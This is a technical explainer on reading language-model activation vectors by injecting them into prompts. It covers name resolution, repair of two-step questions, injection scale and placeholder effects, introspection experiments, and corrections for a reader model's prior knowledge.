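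Many of the early outputs begin in the middle of a name. For "Will Smith", Vicuna's first output is "sonian", followed by a description of a museum, while Pythia's is "& Wesson", followed by a gun maker. The vector at that stage probably represents little more than the word "Smith", because "Will" hasn't reached it yet, and each model continues it into a likely famous name. A layer or two later, both models describe the actor. The early outputs therefore don't show that Pythia considered Great Britain before deciding on Alexander.

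To quantify this, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested Vicuna on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure things, and scored its descriptions by their word overlap with Wikipedia. Scores were much lower for obscure subjects, and moving vectors from the 7B model to the 13B model generally raised scores for both groups. The test can't distinguish whether a low score means that the subject model never combined the parts of the name or that the reader lacked the information to describe it.

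### Repairing a two-step question

A model may know that Microsoft created Visual Basic Script and that Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, yet fail to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 such questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. They then tried to repair the failures by moving a vector:

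1. Run the model on "the company that created Visual Basic Script" alone and save the vector at the last token from some layer $\ell$.
2. Run it on "The current CEO of" and overwrite the vector at "of" with the saved one at some layer $\ell^*$.
3. Let the model write 20 tokens and check whether they include "Satya Nadella".
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers, and count the question as solved if any pair works.

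This solved 50% of the questions, compared with 19.57% when the model completed the full question. Adding "Let's think step by step" in front, a common way to get chain-of-thought reasoning, solved 35.71%. That condition also allowed only 20 tokens, barely enough to write out one step. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, not a competitor to chain of thought. They also note that they knew how each question was built, and so where to cut it.

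The repair supplies no new facts, so in the cases it fixed, the model already had the facts it needed but failed to combine them. This may be because "The current CEO of" comes before the company, and a token can't draw on later ones. Only the positions at the end can draw on both parts, and there the model must identify Microsoft and then look up its CEO in a single pass. The repair worked best when the vector was put back at layers 6 to 16 of 40, which left most of the network for the second lookup.

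In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on six models with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They used the description prompt from *Patchscopes* to look for the intermediate name, John Lennon, at the word "Imagine", and for the answer, Yoko Ono, at the final word. Among the questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate name first became readable at layer 7.7 on average, and the answer at layer 16.9. In four of the six models, the intermediate name appeared later when the model got the question wrong, although the difference was often small.

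Biran and colleagues' own repair doesn't require knowing how the question was built. They took a vector from a later layer and put it back into an earlier layer, at the same position of the same prompt, which gives the model a second pass through some of its layers. For 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers led to the right answer. This supports the idea that the first step often finishes too late for the layers that could do the second. Because the search tries so many pairs, some successes may be luck, and repeating it with unrelated vectors would show how many. Biran and colleagues say the technique isn't practical yet because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

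### Could the source text have given the same answers?

In the test on facts about names, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only the facts that GPT-J could produce when asked in words. GPT-J would therefore have scored 100% if given the name itself, and could only match that or do worse with the vector. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) later repeated six of the twelve tasks on newer models, and plain text worked better than this kind of injection on all six.

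The TextWorld result has the same weakness. The passage states that the wooden door is closed, so the model reading the vector may have needed only a trace of that phrase to answer. Giving LLaMA the passage as text and asking it the same questions would have shown how many errors came from reading a vector and how many from the questions being hard.

These experiments show that a vector keeps a good deal of information about its source text, and that an untrained reader can extract some of it. They can't show that reading a vector reveals anything about the model that we couldn't learn by giving the model the text and asking. The trolley readings were an attempt to find such information, since the prompt doesn't contain the model's reason for saying "Yes". But nobody knows the true reason, so nobody can score the readings.

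The source text also doesn't show at which layer the model combines "Alexander" with "Great", or when Lennon becomes available for the second step. Injection provides evidence on such questions, although the model reading the vector may have inferred Lennon's name from one that holds only "the performer of Imagine".

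## Why should a model understand a vector placed where a word belongs?

Nothing in a language model's ordinary training involves reading activation vectors. The input always consists of tokens, so during training the first layer of GPT-J only ever received about 50,000 different vectors, one for each entry in its vocabulary. A vector from layer 14 isn't one of them. For the model to describe such a vector correctly, and for the description to tell us something about the model, five assumptions have to hold:

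1. The layers share a format, so that a vector from a late layer makes sense at an early one.
2. The vector's length and offset are close to what the injection layer normally receives.
3. The prompt gets the model to treat the placeholder as a word or a message.
4. One vector from one position holds the information the researcher wants.
5. Whatever the reader can extract is something the subject model represents or uses.

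### Do the layers share a format?

Chen and colleagues argue that they do, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Leaving out normalisation again, the final scores are

$$W_U h_L = W_U h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} W_U (a_k + m_k).$$

The contents of the stream after layer $\ell$ therefore contribute directly to the final scores, in the same coordinates as what later layers add. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that this leads to a unified representation across layers, in which a vector from layer 50 would keep its meaning at layer 3. They rely on their experiments to support this.

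The weak point in this argument is that self-interpretation often needs an early layer to read what a late one wrote, while the sum shows only that the end of the model can read what earlier layers wrote. In ordinary processing, layer 4 never receives anything from layer 50, so it isn't trained to process layer 50's output. Later layers can also erase a concept from one direction and write it in another. The logit lens's failures on BLOOM and GPT-Neo suggest that the format of representations does change between the middle of a model and its end.

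Some results are better than this objection implies. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every pair of source and injection layers on facts about names. Readings worked best across a broad region where both layers were early or in the middle, so the layers didn't have to match exactly. Their repair of two-step questions also worked with vectors from most source layers. But when they used learned mappings to move vectors between a smaller and a larger model, layers at matching depths gave the best results.

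The clearest evidence against a shared format comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took vectors from a middle-to-late layer, scaled them to the same length, and put each one in place of a token embedding in a copy of the same model. Before further training, the copy wrote nonsense. They attribute this to the model never having received such a vector as a token embedding, and they fixed it by first training the copy on summaries of the source text.

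They mention this in passing, as a reason for the extra training, and give no failure rate. The vectors' length or the prompt could also have caused the nonsense. Chen and colleagues' reader wrote sensible sentences from layer-75 vectors, but they injected those vectors at layer 3. At that layer, a model normally receives a different vector for almost every context, so an unfamiliar one may be less disruptive. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kharlapenko and colleagues could inject SAE features at the input embedding.

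### Which layers are easiest to read?

In the test on facts about names, late layers gave the worst readings, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute to a shift towards predicting the next token. They cite Hernandez and colleagues, whose linear method for decoding facts stayed accurate in late layers only when the next token was the answer. A late vector may still contain the fact in a form that is harder to decode. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that a more flexible function $f$ could recover it, but they didn't test this.

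In the TextWorld experiment the pattern was reversed, and later layers gave better readings. The same explanation may cover both results. After a prompt that asks for states and ends with "wooden door", the most likely next words are about whether the door is open or closed, so a late vector would hold the state the researchers were looking for. If this is right, later layers are better for questions about what the model is about to write, and earlier layers for questions about what a name refers to.

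Some of the advantage of early layers probably comes from the reader, since a vector injected early passes through more of its layers. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method, estimates how a vector at some layer tends to shift the model's later outputs and lists the tokens the vector promotes, without rerunning the later layers on a new prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, its results are noisy in early layers and most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

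### Length and offset

Activation vectors at a given layer don't scatter evenly around zero. They have an average, $\bar h_\ell$, and each one differs from it by some amount $\delta$ that depends on the text. If $\bar h_k$ is the average at the injection layer, an injected vector is

$$h_\ell = \bar h_k + (\bar h_\ell - \bar h_k) + \delta.$$

The reader's later layers normally receive $\bar h_k$ plus something specific to the text. Here they also receive the difference between the two averages, which is the same for every vector from layer $\ell$. Scaling the vector changes all its parts together, so it can't remove this error, but adding a fixed correction can. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, a single learned offset accounted for about 85% of the improvement over untrained injection, though some of that gain may have come from steering the reader towards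 the style of the training labels.

The same paper shows how poorly a model can describe an uncorrected vector. Its researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" for almost 50,000 Wikipedia topics. They took the vector at layer 19 and subtracted the average over topics. This leaves $\delta$ without either average, so the injected vector has no offset. They injected it as a token embedding and checked which topic the untrained model's description resembled most. This was the right topic in 0.04% of cases when the vector had a fixed length, and in 1.3% when they tried six lengths and kept the best description. The right topic was among the closest hundred in 17.2% of cases, so the descriptions weren't entirely unrelated. With a trained correction, the right topic was identified more than 90% of the time, which means the vectors already contained the information needed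 to identify it.

Even a vector of the right length can push the model reading it out of its normal range, because a pretrained model has never learned to turn injected vectors into text. According to Barez and colleagues, the most prominent content may then survive while other parts are distorted or lost. Users will notice if the result is nonsense, but partial damage may produce a fluent description that leaves out half of what the vector held. So if a description doesn't mention a topic, that is weak evidence that the vector lacks it.

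### Does the model treat the placeholder as a word?

Language models can respond to input vectors that don't match any token, such as the trained prompt in *Future Lens*, but Pal and colleagues optimised those vectors for their purpose. An activation vector hasn't been optimised in this way, so the model has to rely on the surrounding words to determine what to do with it.

Models don't always understand a vector placed where a word belongs. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the vectors for "Paris Hilton" from Vicuna 13B and injected each one at the layer it came from, in place of an "x". Over the first six layers, the descriptions went from rigatoni to Hilton Hotels to Paris Hilton. From layer 7 onwards, the model described the letter instead, writing things like "x is a placeholder". The later vectors probably still represented Paris Hilton, but injecting a vector later also leaves the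 ordinary "x" in place for more layers, which causes more contamination.

A model may also lack the skill of describing vectors. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that models don't always have this skill without fine-tuning, and that a small amount of training gave clearly better results than injecting vectors without training.

### One vector, many concepts

The question "What is the meaning of X?" suggests that X has one meaning, but an activation vector usually combines many. The vector at "wooden door" may represent the door, its state, the style of a text adventure, the grammar of the sentence and several possible next words. The model describing the vector has to select from these, and will probably mention whatever the vector represents most strongly.

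Suppose a vector of length 1 is the sum of 50 equally long directions at right angles to each other. Each direction then has length $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. If we instead inject one of them alone as an SAE feature of length 1, its concept is about seven times as strong as it was in the mixture. We could multiply the mixture by seven to match that strength, but the whole vector would then be seven times its normal length, which may push the reader out of its usual range. Real vectors are less regular, and a few strong directions may dominate the rest.

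We can also isolate a concept by taking the difference between two activations. If we subtract the average vector for many "Tell me about" prompts from the vector for "Tell me about bread", the parts that represent the request and the chat format mostly cancel, leaving a vector that is mainly about bread. But someone has to choose what to subtract, which is easy when the researcher has picked the concept and much harder when the aim is to find out what an unknown vector contains.

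The failure on Wikipedia topics shows that isolating a concept also isn't enough. The untrained reader did much better on SAE features from the same model family. The researchers had a model write texts from each description and checked whether the texts activated the feature. For one set of features, 30.1% did, compared with 36.6% of texts based on existing auto-interp labels. The topic test used a different measure, so its results aren't directly comparable with these, but the gap between the two tests is large enough to suggest that the kind of vector matters.

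The information may also be spread over several positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, their trained reader described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used a second trained model to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the activation at that token alone. When they scaled the difference up enough, Opus switched to the new rhyme about half the time. They suggest that it may not have switched more often because the plan was spread across tokens, because it mattered more at another layer, or because the conversion into vectors was imperfect. If part of the plan was at other tokens, a description of the line break alone would miss it.

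### What does a correct reading show?

Once a vector is moved to a new prompt, nothing else from the source prompt can enter the description. The layers after the injection can still add facts, as in the example of the largest city in the United States. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore conclude only that the model's own computation can extract an attribute from the vector, and they say explicitly that the vector need not encode the attribute itself.

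Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible probe can learn to construct the right answer from noise, because its training rewards it for matching the labels. An untrained reader avoids this problem because it isn't fitted to the labels.

No description can settle whether the subject model uses the information. The couplet experiment provides some evidence that it does, because the rhyme changed when the researchers changed the vector.

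### Noticing a vector instead of reading it

A related experiment tested whether a model can detect an added vector. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The vectors represented 50 words, and each was the model's activation for one word minus its average activation for other words. Lindsey added one vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without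 an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

The injection test behind this 20% adds the vector to normal processing and requires the model to recognise that something is out of place, so the figure isn't an accuracy rate for self-interpretation. In self-interpretation, the model only has to describe what is in the placeholder slot, and it can do so without registering anything unusual. Lindsey writes that methods like *SelfIE* in a sense "trick" models into analysing their own states. The injection test also takes and adds the vector at the same layer, so it doesn't test whether a vector from a late layer makes sense at an early one.

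In another experiment, Lindsey added the vector for a word such as "bread" to the tokens of an unrelated sentence. The models could often repeat the sentence and also name the added word when asked what word they were thinking about. A vector added in the later part of the model can apparently stay separate from the text. This may be one reason placeholder methods usually work better when they inject the vector early, so that it takes the place of the word.

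Detecting a vector also doesn't require understanding it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without reliable access to its content, and then guess. Even the detection rate may be somewhat inflated, since in one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen also said it had the feeling of having hands in 29% of cases.

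The vector was still present while the models wrote their answers, so it could also have pushed them directly towards the right word. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this by removing the injection before asking the question, so that only the keys and values in the cache still carry its effects. This is closer to reading a placeholder, whose contents also reach the answer through the cache. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access such effects, the model detected the injection in 39.9% of cases, with 0.8% false alarms. Without any document, the injection had almost no effect on its answers.

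## How much do the strength of the vector and the wording of the prompt matter?

An SAE feature is a direction with no natural length, so anyone who injects one must choose its strength. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that this choice often determines whether the description is good. They injected features into Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, at 32 scales between 0 and 200, and asked for the meaning of the word "X". At low scales, the model gave contradictory explanations of the same feature. At high scales, it gave definitions that would fit almost any feature, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words". The useful range lay in between and varied by feature.

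Normalisation is probably part of the explanation, though nobody has tested this directly. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it, so the first layer after the injection processes the same input at every scale. It computes the same output $u$ and adds it to the injected vector, giving $s v + u$, where $v$ is the feature and $s$ is the scale. The scale only determines how much of the sum is $v$. If $v$ has length 1 and $u$ has length 10, a feature at scale 1 is hard to find after a single layer. At scale 200, each layer can barely change the vector, so the model can't do much with it.

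### Fluent at every scale

The model's description reads equally well whether the vector's scale is right or wrong. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* gives the example of feature 41101 from an SAE for one of Meta's Llama models. The untrained model described the feature at three scales. The researchers then had a model write texts to fit each description and checked how many activated the feature.

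| Scale | Description | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | a small hill or mound of earth, sometimes a burial site | 0% |
| 2.0 | a device that detects and reports an event, such as an alarm | 17% |
| 3.0 | a formal meeting or announcement | 3% |

The feature responds to event handlers, pieces of code that run when something happens, such as a mouse click. When a trained adapter described the feature this way, texts written to fit its descriptions activated the feature 98 to 100% of the time. In hindsight, the alarm definition was close, and a formal meeting is an event in another sense, so the model may have picked up the idea of an event without its connection to code. A reader who didn't already know what the feature responds to would see only three confidently worded definitions.

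Running the model again at the same scale would have produced the same text, because it chose the most probable token at every step. The researchers say they picked this example because it was striking, so we can't tell from it how often readings vary this much.

A scale that works well for one model may be useless for another. For Gemma 2B, the best scale was often between 30 and 50. The Llama experiments injected vectors at the token embedding and used scales from 0.1 to 23.3. A commenter on the post by Kharlapenko and colleagues suggested finding the scale by comparing the feature's length with the average length of the other token vectors in the prompt.

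Trained readers already use a similar rule. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to describe SAE features. They scaled each feature's vector to a fixed fraction of the average length of the vectors already at the placeholder positions, then added it there. On one test set, the 27-billion-parameter reader's descriptions agreed with existing labels in 51 to 54% of cases for fractions from 0.1 to 1, but in only 19% at 0.01. They trained and tested each reader at the same strength, so these results don't show that a single reader can work across a tenfold range. Without fine-tuning, the same model's descriptions agreed with the labels in 1.6% of cases, though a search over scales might have improved that figure.

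### Choosing a scale without knowing the answer

Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a measurement that would identify the useful range automatically. Their first, self-similarity, tests whether the feature has reached the position where the answer begins. It compares the feature $d$ with $r_s$, the layer-16 activation vector at the last prompt token when the scale is $s$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(s) = \frac{r_s \cdot d}{\lVert r_s \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}.$$

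Self-similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It isn't enough to identify the best scale alone, because it keeps rising after the explanations have become generic. A stronger vector probably leaves a stronger trace at the last token whether or not the model can interpret it.

The second metric is the entropy of the first answer token,

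$$H(s) = -\sum_t P_s(t) \log P_s(t),$$

where $P_s(t)$ is the probability that the answer starts with token $t$. Entropy is low when the model is confident about how to begin, which we might expect if it has recognised the feature. It rises at high scales, so it catches the generic explanations that self-similarity misses. It also often has a local minimum near the best scale. But its lowest value overall is usually at a smaller scale, and sometimes at 0, where the injected vector contains nothing to describe. A model can be confident about its first word for other reasons, for example because many definitions start with "a".

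The composite metric combines the two after normalising them to similar ranges:

$$\mathrm{composite}(s) = \alpha \, \mathrm{sim}(s) - (1-\alpha)\, H(s).$$

Here is an invented example, with each metric divided by its maximum and $\alpha = 0.5$:

| Scale | Self-similarity | Entropy | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
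| 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Selecting by self-similarity alone would give scale 200, and selecting by entropy alone would give scale 0. The composite gives 40. But if we set $\alpha$ to 0.8, the composite is 0.54 at scale 40 and 0.60 at scale 200, so we get a generic explanation again. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ much. In the comments, they mention random spikes in the curves and say that a person or a peak-finding algorithm could sometimes choose a better scale.

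The researchers report that the composite puts the best scale in its top three much more often than either metric alone, but they don't give the percentages. Their manual check of 100 features gives some idea of how often it fails, though these features were probably harder than average because another model had judged their explanations to disagree with existing labels. By a lenient standard, the model wrote a correct explanation for 68 of the features, but for 5 of those 68 no correct explanation was in the top three. By a stricter standard, it wrote a correct explanation for 59, and 10 of those had none in the top three. The researchers relied on their own judgement of what each feature meant, which they describe as potentially very inaccurate. Users also have to work out for themselves which of the top three explanations, if any, is correct.

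Self-similarity is more useful for detecting features that the method can't explain at any scale. If its peak is low, the explanations are usually wrong, but there are exceptions both ways. One feature, which seems to represent one thing referring to another, had low self-similarity even though the model partly captured its meaning. Another, connected with "Sara" and "trace", had high self-similarity, but the model failed to explain it.

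Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that a peak above about 0.01 generally indicates success, though the threshold varies by layer. That is low, since two random directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. A score of 0.01 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what random vectors would score in the same test.

### A feature with a spelling but no meaning

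Some features are hard to describe at any scale because the prompt calls for the wrong kind of description. For the feature that is active on words starting with "Char", the definition prompt produced "a give or gift" and a description of something beautiful, pleasant or charming, presumably from "charm".

The question calls for the part of a dictionary entry that comes after the word itself, so the answer doesn't need to include "Char". The same problem affects a feature that is most active on the word "compile". The model's output gives a rough definition of compiling but doesn't include the word.

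The repetition prompt avoids this problem. The model can't write a fourth "X" by giving a definition, so it is more likely to produce a token that the feature represents, as it partly did for "Char". But this prompt doesn't help with features that have low self-similarity, because the curves for the two prompts often look alike. When repetition fails completely, the model produces a blank or "repeat" at most scales and unrelated tokens at the others.

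A model trained to describe features can state a spelling pattern directly. Meng and colleagues' fine-tuned model described a feature that was active on words such as "guarana" and "guillaume" as "gu- prefix". Their model was different and much larger, and was trained on feature labels, but the result suggests that a feature's direction can carry spelling information even if the usual question about meaning doesn't reveal it.

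### When the placeholder affects the answer

Minh Nguyen, the commenter who suspected that the model was defining the letter X, first found that replacing "word" in the question with "concept" or "number" slightly changed the explanations at high scales. Nguyen then cut the prompt to a few words to reduce this influence, but the explanations still drifted towards letters. For the "Char" feature, one explanation was that "char" most often means a single letter of the alphabet. The model may have been describing the feature in that case, because `char` is also the name of a data type for single characters in many programming languages.

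Replacing the X with the special token for unreadable text helped the model name the "Char" feature's token. Five of the six posted explanations included "char", and Nguyen put the rate at about 80%. But the model still made up a meaning for the token, and its definitions were as inconsistent as before. They included an informal word for an interesting person, a piece of metal or fruit, and a sheet of felt.

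Gemma's other special tokens worked less well, and so did repeating the placeholder 10 to 50 times. Kharlapenko and colleagues had also tried three copies, with little benefit, although *SelfIE* normally uses five. Injecting the vector at an earlier layer made Nguyen's explanations clearer, which fits the idea that the ordinary placeholder was contaminating them. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* also uses a reserved token as the placeholder, but notes that this isn't necessary when the vector overwrites the token embedding.

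Nguyen's most impressive result came from adding context to the prompt. Nguyen took 5 to 10 passages that activate the "compile" feature, replaced the word "compile" with the placeholder and injected the feature there. The model then named "compile" at every scale from 10 to 100. However, one of the passages was about using web beacons to "compile" information, and a language model could probably guess the missing word without any vector. Nguyen doesn't report running the prompt without the injection, so we can't tell how much the vector contributed. The prompt also requires passages that activate the feature, and avoiding the need for such passages was one of the main reasons to use self-interpretation.

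### How to check a reading

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) argues that a reliable reading needs an explicit check against the vector, partly because related experiments on detecting injected concepts gave results that depended on the layer, the strength and the wording. For an untrained reader, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Inject the vector at the token embedding, or use a placeholder with little meaning of its own. Overwriting the embedding removes the placeholder's influence by design. The evidence for a neutral placeholder is Nguyen's informal trial.
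2. Try about a dozen scales, each roughly 1.6 times the one before. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* used a grid like this and tested it on a small sample to find the best six neighbouring scales. Centring the grid on the typical length of a token vector is a sensible but untested idea for untrained readers.
3. Use both the definition prompt and the repetition prompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried this and show a handful of examples.
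4. Run both prompts without an injection. Chen and colleagues make this comparison for individual words, but using it to reject whole descriptions is only a sensible control.
5. Repeat the test with several random vectors of the same lengths. This is another untested control. It would show what the model writes when there is nothing to read, such as the "apple" that Qwen guessed so often in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment.
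6. Reject descriptions whose meaning changes between neighbouring scales, and those that also appear without an injection or with random vectors. Feature 41101 shows why this could help, but nobody has measured how many errors it would catch.

A generic definition can stay the same over a wide range of scales, so the last step can't rely on stability alone. The comparison with random vectors should catch most of these definitions. The step will also reject some correct readings. If a feature's useful range is narrow, only one scale in the grid may fall inside it, so the right description will appear once and look unstable. Trying more scales near a local minimum of the entropy might recover it.

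For SAE features, we can also test the remaining descriptions by writing texts that fit them and checking whether the feature is active, as with feature 41101. But if we choose the description with the best score, that score will tend to be too high, because it is partly luck. Suppose a description has a true success rate of 50%, and we test six copies of it on ten new texts each. The best of the six scores will average about 70%. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* therefore chooses a description with one set of texts and reports its score on another.

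The best scale also depends on what the description is for. With a trained adapter, the model described one feature as "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" at scale 0.5 and as "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" at scale 1.3. (SIMD instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.) The broad description was much better for recognising existing texts that activate the feature. But all of the new texts written to fit the narrow description activated the feature, and none of those written to fit the broad description did.

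## Does the description come from the vector or from what the reader already knows?

The model that describes a vector has learned many facts in training, such as that broccoli is green and that New Zealand uses dollars. It needs this knowledge to turn a vector into sentences, but the description can end up reflecting that knowledge instead of the vector's contents. A good scale and a good prompt don't prevent this, because a description can be fluent, stable and even true without coming from the vector.

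### A purple broccoli

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, built a test in which the source text contradicts the reader model's learned associations. One source prompt is "Here is a purple broccoli". When they injected the vector at "broccoli" in place of "x" in the question "The color of x is green or purple?", the model answered "green".

The color test uses 1,146 everyday nouns. For each noun, Gong and colleagues counted which colors appear near it in RedPajama, a public imitation of Llama's training text. The most frequent color is the expected one, and the second most frequent goes into the source prompt. They then asked each model to choose between the two colors for the bare noun, once with each color listed first, and called the noun biased if the model chose the expected color both times. Llama 2 7B had 166 biased nouns, Llama 3.2 1B had 344, Llama 3 8B had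 483 and Qwen3 4B had 516. Three smaller sets cover gender, culture and age. They include occupations that a model associates with men or with women.

Faithfulness, measured as how often the answer matches the source prompt, was on average 18.84% lower for biased nouns than for the other nouns. The difference ranged from 11.84 to 28.47% depending on the model. The models still named the color from the source prompt for 23 to 48% of the biased nouns.

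Word frequency explains part of the bias. When the gap between the two colors' counts grew by one standard deviation, the odds that a noun was biased rose by a factor of 5.7 to 9.3. But the gap is a weak predictor for individual nouns. When a biased noun was compared with an unbiased one, the biased noun had the larger gap only 58 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A reader that answers "green" may still have used the vector. The vector at "broccoli" may encode the color only weakly. If it encodes only "broccoli", then "green" is a reasonable answer.

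### Subtracting the expected answer

Gong and colleagues' correction compares two versions of the question. In the patched version, the vector replaces the placeholder. In the unpatched version, the actual word is there instead, as in "The color of broccoli is green or purple?", so the model can answer only from general knowledge. Each version gives every possible next token $y$ a score $l(y)$, called a logit. The corrected probabilities are

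$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, l_{\text{patched}}(y) - \alpha\, l_{\text{unpatched}}(y)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Here is an example with invented logits and $\alpha = 1$:

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Unpatched | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Corrected | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The corrected score for green is 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0, and for purple it is 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0, so the answer changes to purple. Purple was 2.0 behind green with the plain word but only 0.5 behind with the vector, so the vector moved the comparison 1.5 towards purple. The correction adds this movement again, multiplied by $\alpha$. Purple's lead becomes $-0.5 + 1.5\alpha$, so it wins when $\alpha$ is greater than 1/3.

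For longer answers, the procedure repeats at every token. It is most reliable when both versions continue with the same chosen token. If the unpatched version generates its own continuation, the two texts diverge, and the difference between their logits reflects the different texts as well as the vector.

On the biased nouns, the correction raised the rate of matches with the source prompt in all four models. Gong and colleagues describe the gain as up to 33% in relative terms, but their figures show up to 33 percentage points. Llama 3 8B's rate more than doubled, from 23.4% to 56.4%. Telling the models to use only evidence from the input was less reliable. It raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on colors from 39.1% to 58.6% but lowered Qwen3 4B's score on gender from 34.8% to 8.7%.

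The results don't show how much of the gain comes from reading the vector better. Suppose a meaningless vector leads the reader to give both colors a logit of 2.0. With the same unpatched logits, the corrected scores are 1.0 for green and 3.0 for purple, so the answer is purple even though the vector contains no information about color. The correction favors the less common color whenever a vector weakens the reader's usual preference, even if the reader can't interpret the vector. Gong and colleagues' test can't detect this because the source prompt always contains the less common color, so always naming that color would score 100%. The test would also need vectors from "Here is a green broccoli" and "Here is a broccoli" for comparison.

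A model can also score 50% on a two-option test by always picking the first option, because the researchers averaged over both orders. Llama 3.2 1B scored exactly 50% on the age task both before and after the correction. The open-ended version of the color test avoids this problem. In that version, the models matched the source prompt in 5 to 18% of cases before the correction and 48 to 70% after it, although the examples in the prompt also paired other nouns with their less common colors.

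The correction also requires knowing which word to put in the unpatched question. This is easy for a vector at "broccoli" but much harder for the vector at "in" after "Madison Square Garden is located", where the interesting content isn't about the word "in". An SAE feature has no source word. Gong and colleagues also chose the injection layer partly by comparing the scores of the right answer and the expected answer, which someone reading an unknown vector can't do.

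### Giving the model the text instead

Most tests of readers contain no conflict like the purple broccoli, so a reader that recognises the name in a vector can often supply the right fact from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues measured how much of a reader's success this could explain by giving Llama 3.1 8B the source text and the question as plain text, without a vector. In one example, the source text is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and the question asks for the official currency.

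Over six kinds of facts, the text-only model averaged 64%. A copy of Llama fine-tuned to answer questions about vectors, and given the vectors of every token in the source text, also averaged 64%. Injecting a single vector without training, as in *Patchscopes*, averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, another open model, the averages were 68% for text, 61% for the fine-tuned reader and 27% for injection without training.

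Even with these scores, the readers must have used their vectors. They never received the source text, so the information about which country or athlete the question concerned must have come from the vectors.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a reader could answer questions using only the text recoverable from the vectors. They trained models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a passage from its layer-15 vectors, then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstruction and the question. Reconstructions from the vectors of all tokens were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in short word sequences. With only the last token's vector, the better of two reconstruction models scored 13. That model turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the event type and year but gets the stadium wrong.

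The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B. "Rebuilt text" means that the model answered from a reconstruction.

| Kind of fact | Original text | Rebuilt text, all vectors | Fine-tuned reader, all vectors | Rebuilt text, one vector | Untrained injection, one vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 82 | 82 | 79 | 44 | 31 |
| Country that a food comes from | 58 | 59 | 45 | 25 | 21 |
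| Athlete's position | 59 | 58 | 66 | 21 | 41 |
| Athlete's sport | 76 | 76 | 84 | 49 | 73 |
| Company behind a product | 67 | 68 | 67 | 39 | 32 |
| Star's constellation | 43 | 42 | 41 | 5 | 28 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 | 31 | 38 |

When all vectors are available, text inversion could explain the fine-tuned reader's average score, but it explains some tasks less well than others. On the two questions about athletes, the reader scored 7 or 8 points higher than the model given only the original text. The scoring may have caused this gap, because an answer had to appear within 20 tokens and the text-only model tended to write long replies, whereas the reader had learned to be brief.

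The case is weaker for a single vector. Rebuilt text did at least as well as injection on three tasks and much worse on the other three. The vector may therefore contain information that the reconstruction missed, but a generous scoring rule also raised the injection scores.

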